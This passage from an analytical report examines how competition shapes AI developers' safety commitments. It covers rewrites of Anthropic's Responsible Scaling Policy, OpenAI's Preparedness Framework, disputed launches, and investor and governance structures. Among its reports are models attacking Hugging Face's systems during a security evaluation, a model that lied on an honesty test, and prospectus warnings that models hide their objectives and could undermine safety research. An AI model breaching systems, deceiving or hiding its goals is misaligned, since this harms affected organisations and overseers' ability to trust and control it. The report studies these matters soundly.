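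The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the researchers told it to play an executive with a large appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%). Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

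It is also doubtful whether some models followed the game. In the researchers' tests, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do better, but a choice that looks strategic may still come from the wording of the instructions, so these results are poor evidence about how people would behave, let alone companies.

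### From players to companies

A laboratory game can hold the rules constant while the state of the race changes, which is impossible with real developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic both loosen a rule in the same year, one may be copying the other, or both may be responding to the same customers. Players in the experiment had few other reasons to react to an opponent's last move, so the results give some support to the idea that one firm's carelessness can spread to another, even when the people involved aren't especially fond of risk.

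The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI developers. A participant playing for points decides alone and within a short session, while a developer has a board, lawyers and safety staff who may argue for weeks over a release. Those people could slow a panicked reaction, or make it worse if investors press them to catch up. The players also knew which choice was unsafe and what the maximum risk was, but developers often disagree about both.

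The experiment differs most from the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh in who an unsafe choice can hurt. An unsafe choice in the game could ruin only the player who made it, so the experiment is closer to private safety than to public safety. In the models, a disaster ruins every firm, including one that had been careful or had fallen behind. To test those models, researchers would need a game in which one player's unsafe choices could ruin both players.

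## Safety commitments rewritten under competition

Successive versions of a developer's safety framework show how it responds to rivals. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. OpenAI has made two very different statements about what it would do if a rival pulled ahead or behaved recklessly. Both companies began with public promises of caution and have prospered, so if competition has made them less careful, it has done so by leading them to adapt.

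### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built its first policy, in 2023, from "if-then" commitments. If a model became dangerous in a particular way, such as by being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have matching safeguards ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, says Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

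Anthropic's promise left the safeguards for the most dangerous future models largely undefined, and the company hoped to define them later. In October 2024 it also stated in a new footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) summarises the company's other early changes. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three, because the shorter deadline had left staff too little time to develop better tests. It also added a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. In March 2025 it added another, for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that might reach that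 level. In May 2025 it decided that its third-level security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders, and in the same month it applied that standard to its models for the first time.

Anthropic tightened some of its safety commitments and loosened others, and it gave technical reasons for the changes. It argued, for instance, that few employees could steal a model and that the larger danger came from many users getting around the safeguards. The changelog entries for 2024 and 2025 don't mention competitors.

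### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In the third version of the policy, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

A version of the pause remains in an appendix about competitors. It applies only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's commitments for such a model depend on its competitors.

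| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay if necessary |
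| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic does not list the situation in the last row, which is the one the market selection argument describes, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Its promise to delay when it is in the lead may rarely apply. The leading American developers are usually close together, and they keep their strongest models secret, so Anthropic would find it hard to get clear evidence that nobody else was close.

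In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for counting a model as highly capable. The company would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. That aim is reasonable, but the clarification also delays the point at which the appendix applies. This version was still in force in December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

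### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) attributed the February rewrite partly to ambiguous test results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that a model would help a real attacker. A slower laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

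Anthropic had also hoped that governments would eventually require similar safeguards of everyone, but American federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. It thought that one company alone might be unable to build the strongest safeguards in its old plan, and quoted a report by the research organisation RAND, which had judged that securing a model against the world's best state hackers was "currently not possible".

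In the policy, Anthropic uses an argument from the theory of competitive races. It says that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it weakened the promise in anticipation of the problem.

Gallagher quotes some blunter statements in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous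 abilities, but he doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

Karnofsky makes the best argument for the rewrite. When a test is ambiguous and a positive result would halt the business, employees have a strong motive to read it as negative, so a company that can admit a danger without having to stop may be more honest about it. The obvious objection is that the pressure disappeared because the company no longer has to act when it admits a danger. Anthropic kept some consequences, however. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks its models pose and explain why the benefits justify them. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models already being dangerous, both its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

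In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard safety policies that became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs wouldn't accept limits that reduced their returns. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements bound only Anthropic. Anthropic gives a similar explanation, and the two disagree mainly about whether the company should have kept its promise anyway.

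### OpenAI's two statements about rivals

OpenAI made its best-known promise about competitors in its 2018 Charter. If a safety-minded project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

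This kind of promise would end the race between two developers when one was close to success. But OpenAI would have to decide for itself that a rival was both careful and close to success, and it has reasons to doubt both. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also don't trust each other. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) describes a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had accused Anthropic of "doublespeak".

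In April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the rules under which it tests models for severe risks. Under the framework, employees who assess a model make recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The update added that OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

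OpenAI set four conditions for adjusting its safety commitments in response to a rival. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would publicly admit the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

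OpenAI said in 2018 that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and in 2025 that it might relax its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The two positions are compatible, but a careless release seems far more likely than OpenAI agreeing that a competitor deserves to win.

The 2025 statement makes most sense for dangers that a rival has already made unavoidable. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from another company's model, OpenAI protects few people by withholding the same instructions. The reasoning fails when each model adds a danger of its own, because two AI systems that might escape their developers' control are more dangerous than one, however careless the rival was.

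If every developer reserved the right to adjust its safeguards in response to rivals, a single reckless launch could weaken safeguards across the industry. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it could loosen its own, but it would judge for itself whether it had met them. Anthropic had published a similar footnote six months before OpenAI's statement. It is unknown whether OpenAI copied the idea, but companies can imitate exceptions as easily as safeguards.

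The new rules drew criticism at once. Fortune (2025) reports objections to the statement about rivals and to a change that made it voluntary to test whether a model might spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

### Commitments that gave way to launches

A company can also leave its rules alone and release a model that seems to break them. The Midas Project describes several such cases.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher writes that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI said in the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's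 standard.

Gallagher reports that OpenAI responded by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also work on its own over long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, tying safeguards to an ability it can't measure well leaves it a lot of room to decide in favour of a launch.

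In the same month, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

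In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty. One week later it broke the rule by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for programming.

The xAI case is the clearest because the company set a numerical target and its model missed it by more than 20 points. The claim about Google is based on timing, and Google may well have run the extra tests without publishing them. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its findings can't show how often companies keep their commitments without anyone noticing. The findings also don't show that a particular rival caused any of these decisions. OpenAI's launch, Google's launch and Anthropic's rewrite all happened within one month, which is consistent with a race, but large developers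 release something in most months.

Breaking a safety commitment costs frontier AI developers little. California's SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In early 2026, OpenAI took in that much revenue roughly every 21 minutes.

SB 53 may not cover a developer's most demanding promises. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher finds this document much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could rewrite it two months later without breaking the law. OpenAI also keeps two sets of rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go further.

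### Competition or something else?

Anthropic's appendix shows that it kept its promise to pause for times when it is well ahead and dropped it for times when careless rivals are close. This fits the competition explanation, because if Anthropic had concluded that pausing was useless or impossible in itself, it would have had no reason to keep the promise at all.

Goldman reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion by early March 2026, nearly triple the figure at the end of 2025. A company growing that fast could probably have survived a pause, but it risked losing its place at the frontier, which it believes it needs in order to influence everyone else. The rewrite of its safety commitments is therefore better evidence of an incentive to race than of a market that eliminates careful firms.

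Government pressure is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic published the new policy during its dispute with the Pentagon, but that dispute didn't concern pauses in training, and the company refused to give in to the Pentagon that same week. Anthropic does blame government in its announcement, but for doing too little to bind its rivals.

Better knowledge of the risks explains many of the smaller changes. A company that has run the same tests for a year may find that some waste time and others miss a danger. But knowledge alone doesn't explain why Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause. Based on its tests, it could no longer argue that the biological risk was low, and greater uncertainty about a catastrophe is normally a reason for more caution. Anthropic followed that reasoning in particular cases, applying the stronger safeguards whenever it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed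 a threshold.

The remaining explanation is that the promise was never workable. RAND's judgement supports this in part, because Anthropic could hardly build security that nobody knows how to achieve. But Anthropic had promised to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards, and it could have stopped even if they were impossible to build. Stopping is unworkable only if the company believes that it must keep up with its competitors or that its absence would make the world more dangerous, and both beliefs depend on what those competitors would do.

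### Safeguards that survived and safeguards that companies added

Anthropic kept many of its safety commitments. It promises to maintain or improve the filters and security measures it introduced in May 2025 whatever its rivals do, and thinks it could sustain them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies added filters against biological weapons much like its own. This is evidence for Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", at least for precautions that don't slow a company much.

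Anthropic has also met at least one of its new goals early. It had given itself until January 2027 to build a system that could find ways around its weapons filters as effectively as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

OpenAI became stricter in August 2026 for two reasons, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Early tests also suggested that its upcoming model Astra might have reached Critical, the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework, for hacking. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra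 Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reports. It also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Here, new knowledge of a danger made OpenAI more careful despite competition. The caution may also have helped the company, which was preparing to go public and wanted to reassure governments. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said it would release Astra widely but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. But the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

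For a while OpenAI seemed to have become the more cautious of the two companies. As it slowed down, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later Anthropic announced its six-week training delay anyway. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and not a response to an incident. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

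The appendix on competitors does not seem to have required this delay, since Anthropic had no significant lead. A company can therefore act more carefully than its rules demand, and OpenAI may have acted less carefully than its rules demanded when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so reading the policies alone is not enough to know how a company acted.

Amodei wants all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Anthropic, acting alone, will try a wait of 14 days. He also writes that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, although Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

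### The models that stay inside

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some wanted training to stop. Others thought the problems were fixable. Several employees feared executives would choose profits over safety.

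OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had already postponed some launches because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough.

A developer can keep using a model that it withholds from customers, as with Mythos. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for programming and generating data. The company told Axios that this was one of many exploratory models it never meant to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026), so an unreleased model isn't always a sign of caution.

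Withholding a model also protects the public from only some dangers. It keeps criminals from misusing the model, but the model that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It has sometimes also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. That precaution slows research as well as sales, so it sets a developer back further in a race than withholding the model from customers alone.

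eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, fears competition will eventually push even a careful company to accept greater risks. He doesn't believe Anthropic is cutting corners now. In the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which grades developers' safety practices, gave Anthropic the highest overall mark, a C+, and OpenAI a C. Both received a D+ for their plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Anthropic ranked first even though it had narrowed its central promise a few months earlier, so its rank reflects the other companies' practices as much as its own.

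## Investors, ownership and founders' control

Investors, like customers, can shrink a careful AI developer. They can refuse to fund its next data centre, and they make that choice earlier than customers make theirs, because a developer has to order computing capacity long before it has a finished model to sell.

### How a shortage of capital removes a developer

A developer that can't match its rivals' spending on computing power has to train smaller models or train them later. Customers then have less reason to buy its models, and investors have less reason to fund the next one. This can happen quickly. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build a chatbot, and nine months later Microsoft hired most of its staff. Adept, which was building AI agents, lost much of its team to Amazon in June 2024. Adept said continuing to build its own large models would have meant devoting much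 of its attention to raising money.

Neither company was known as unusually careful or careless. Access to chips probably decides more of these cases than precaution does, although an expensive precaution can make a shortage of chips worse.

Google can pay for much of its AI work from advertising profits, but Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside investors, who usually want a share of future profits and some say in how the company is run. An investor who thinks a developer is too careful can vote against its directors or sue them. Both powers depend on the company's legal form, so founders can remove them in advance, but they cannot stop investors from putting their money elsewhere.

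### OpenAI's search for money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave only about $130 million over the following years, far too little to train large models. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

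The board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and reportedly agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023, without getting a board seat.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had no vote to reverse the decision, but it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three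 of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

In their letter, OpenAI's employees accused the board of saying that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Even a board willing to go that far could not have stopped the work, because the staff could have continued it at Microsoft, which had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

The crisis only partly tested whether a board can put safety before profit. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The board also explained its decision poorly, and a better explanation might have kept more staff on its side. But a board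 trying to stop a dangerous project would also need the cooperation of employees and suppliers who could take the project elsewhere.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit still controls

After the crisis, investors pressed OpenAI to change its structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more ordinary company within two years. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank. The round could shrink to $20 billion if the conversion was not finished by the end of the year.

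OpenAI first planned to end its nonprofit's control as part of converting to a public benefit corporation. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed the conversion in October. The new company has no cap on investors' returns. At the conversion, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

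The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security.

These powers are strong on paper, but at the time of the conversion almost the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling themselves. One exception was the chair of the safety committee, who sat only on the Foundation's board.

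The terms could also change. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure stopped it from selling shares to the public at a reasonable price, it would not be surprising if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI's history supports that worry. It changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025 because it needed more money than the old structure could attract. Investors got better terms both times, although public officials limited those terms in 2025.

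### Anthropic's defences against its shareholders

Anthropic had most of its defences in place before it sold shares to the public, and it added a large one at the sale. The oldest is its status as a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance profit against the company's purpose and to consider the interests of people its conduct affects.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, used Twitter's 2022 sale to explain to the Associated Press how being a public benefit corporation protects Anthropic. Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to own the company, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought it was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Anthropic's directors would have more freedom to refuse such an offer.

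Public benefit corporation status allows a company to be cautious but does little to require it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit, and people whom an AI system might harm cannot. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

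The other defences concern votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which the public could buy.

| Holder | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through a single Class F share | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect three of seven directors | The share follows the public's votes if most founders can't agree, and lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
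| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through a single Class T share | Elects and removes the other four directors | Employees can have the final say on one of the four seats |
| Employees other than the founders, through Class E | Vote on a few protected matters | No say in ordinary shareholder votes through this class |
| Public shareholders, through Class A | Share the remaining 49.9% of the general vote | The founders can outvote them |
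| Business partners such as Amazon and Google, through Class N | A claim on profits | No vote, except where the law requires one |

The founders' power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Dario Amodei owns only about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. A founder could give away nearly all of a stake that size and still help decide how the Class F share votes.

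Going public reduced investors' formal influence. Before the sale, holders of preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The founders' share now decides that seat too. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic will stagger its elections when the founders' share lapses, so that directors serve three-year terms. This would slow down a buyer who wanted to change the company quickly, and the trust would still choose the majority of directors.

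### Who can overrule whom

The trust exists to keep Anthropic to its public purpose. Its members have no financial stake in the company and appoint their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It therefore influences the company mainly through its choice of directors.

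Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes a narrower power that applies to one designated seat among the trust's four. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote.

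The founders already choose three of the seven directors, so one more seat could give them a majority. Suppose the trust tries to remove a designated director who sides with the founders, and the employees vote to keep that director. The founders then have four votes on the board and the trust has three. Because the trust still makes the nominations, the founders cannot install a new ally in the seat, but they can keep one who is already there. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, so a founder would help decide whether to call the employees' vote.

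This arrangement addresses part of what defeated OpenAI's board. It gives employees who might resign over a dispute a legal say in it, which could settle the dispute before anyone leaves. But the arrangement also makes it harder for the trust to act against popular founders, even when the trust is right.

Mowshowitz is also concerned that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. In October 2026 its four members were an executive in global health, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are probably well equipped to notice a broken promise, but they would have to rely heavily on others, including Anthropic's own staff, to judge whether a new model is safe.

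Fortune reports that, before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could also terminate the trust. loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. If ending the trust now takes a vote of all shareholders, outsiders cannot win it without the founders. But the founders' 50.1% offers no protection if the agreement counts only investors' shares.

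### What investors paid for shares with little power

Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic (2026) reports that the public offering and a private sale of non-voting shares, both at $83 a share, raised about $119.5 billion. The often-quoted $81 billion excludes the private sale and extra shares the banks had an option to buy. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, their second day of trading.

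Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to value the stock less. Nobody can observe what an identical company without that status would have been worth. But even a sizeable discount would have done little to limit Anthropic's computing power. If the price had been 10% lower, the company would have had to sell about 157 million more shares to raise the same amount, or roughly 1% of all its stock. This would have diluted existing owners' stakes, but Anthropic could still have bought the chips.

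Weak voting rights don't seem to deter investors much either. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't mean that founders' control causes high returns, since founders of the most promising companies may be able to demand more votes.

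All of these investors bought into a company whose sales were growing fast. Their willingness to give up votes shows that they expected the founders to make money. It is weaker evidence that they would keep funding the founders through a long and expensive pause.

Anthropic's suppliers have a different kind of influence. The seven private buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an investment arm of the chip maker TSMC. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to help pay the rent on it, and now owns about $1 billion of stock.

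Some of this money had already been committed. Google's purchase of about $10 billion halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could have requested from it later. AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards the $5 billion it had promised to invest as Anthropic deployed AMD's chips.

The suppliers' new shares carry no general vote, but their contracts set conditions for releasing money and specify what happens if Anthropic misses its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. Still, the founders' share and the trust don't release Anthropic from its bills. If a precaution reduced sales so far that Anthropic missed a payment, its suppliers would gain influence that they don't have as shareholders under its charter.

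### The conflict between speed and safety in the prospectus

Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It listed the consequences as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", along with damage to the business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). As one would expect in a document for shareholders, the list covers harm to the public mainly through its effect on the company.

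*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic warned that it may become less able to measure how well their goals match what it intended.

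In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice large accelerations in its own research promptly and might do so again, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. It also said that it might soon reach the runaway AI-driven progress defined in its safety policy, though no existing model had done so. Even founders with firm control of the votes cannot slow a company down in time if it notices an acceleration late.

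Mowshowitz goes further and reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes closing the loop as a possible future stage in which AI agents build and train models themselves, so that Claude could continuously improve later versions of Claude.

The passages quoted by Nolan and IT之家 support part of this reading, confirming that Anthropic increasingly relies on AI to speed up its research. But in the November amendment, five days after Mowshowitz published his analysis, Anthropic said it does not intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. It was considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in charge of this work. So Anthropic seems to be counting on AI that makes its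 researchers much faster, not necessarily on AI that replaces them.

"Will lose" is also stronger than anything in those passages. They come from the part of a prospectus where companies list what could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are warnings rather than forecasts. The weaker claim still creates a conflict, because if Anthropic needs AI-assisted research to keep up, slowing that research until safety work catches up puts its position at risk.

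Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety when addressing investors, to sound more like a normal company. If so, investors influenced the company's statements without needing any votes. They seem to have had less effect on its actions, since Anthropic announced its six-week training delay in the same month as the share sale.

### A developer with nothing to sell

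Safe Superintelligence has tried to avoid the product market altogether. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed sides, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. They said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that their business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion within a few months and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, without having released anything.

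Customers cannot punish a company like this for being slow, so it is an exception to selection by customers. But it depends entirely on investors, who bet on Sutskever's reputation as a researcher and presumably expect an enormous return if the project succeeds. That makes them patient, but they still care whether a rival succeeds first.

The company is also small compared with frontier developers. Its $3 billion would have covered about seven weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview that the gap in computing power for research was narrower than such comparisons suggest, because other developers use much of theirs to serve customers. He also said that the plan to release nothing until the end might change, partly because he saw value in letting people experience powerful AI gradually.

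Safe Superintelligence has shown that a developer can get started without customers, but not that one can stay at the frontier without them. Outsiders don't know much about how careful the company is because it publishes very little.

### How far legal control reaches

Anthropic's founders are well protected against investors who want to replace them but less so against a loss of customers, though the company's cash gives them time. Mowshowitz put that cash at $131 billion before the share sale. The sale raised another $117 billion, bringing the total to nearly $250 billion, compared with about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026.

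At the third quarter's rate, sales would be about $67 billion a year, slightly less than those commitments alone. Anthropic could cover the gap and its other costs from its reserves for a while. But Zinner puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion, spread over a much longer period. To pay the rest, Anthropic needs sales to keep growing or investors to keep buying shares, and investors will consider its sales when deciding whether to buy. It could withstand a precaution that hurts sales for one or two quarters, but permanently losing customers would eventually make the founders need money from the investors they had protected themselves against.

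Competition in the product market can also influence founders who have plenty of money, and no share class can prevent this, because the influence comes through the founders' own view of what they must do to compete. When Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause in February 2026, investors did not control its board. Its leaders changed the promise because they believed the company had to stay near the frontier to do any good.

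Founders who control the votes can also pursue whatever they want, cautious or not. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, so shareholders who wanted the company to be more careful with AI could not outvote him. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's structure borrows from Meta's. The main addition is the trust, which matters most if the founders become careless. The trust would then need the support of either the designated director or Anthropic's employees.

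## When buyers pay for safety and when they cannot

Founders who are safe from their shareholders still need customers, who might leave a developer that became careless. The risk of losing customers restrains sellers of some products well and others hardly at all, depending mostly on how soon buyers find out that a seller has cut corners and whether the buyers themselves are harmed.

### Why a seller keeps its word

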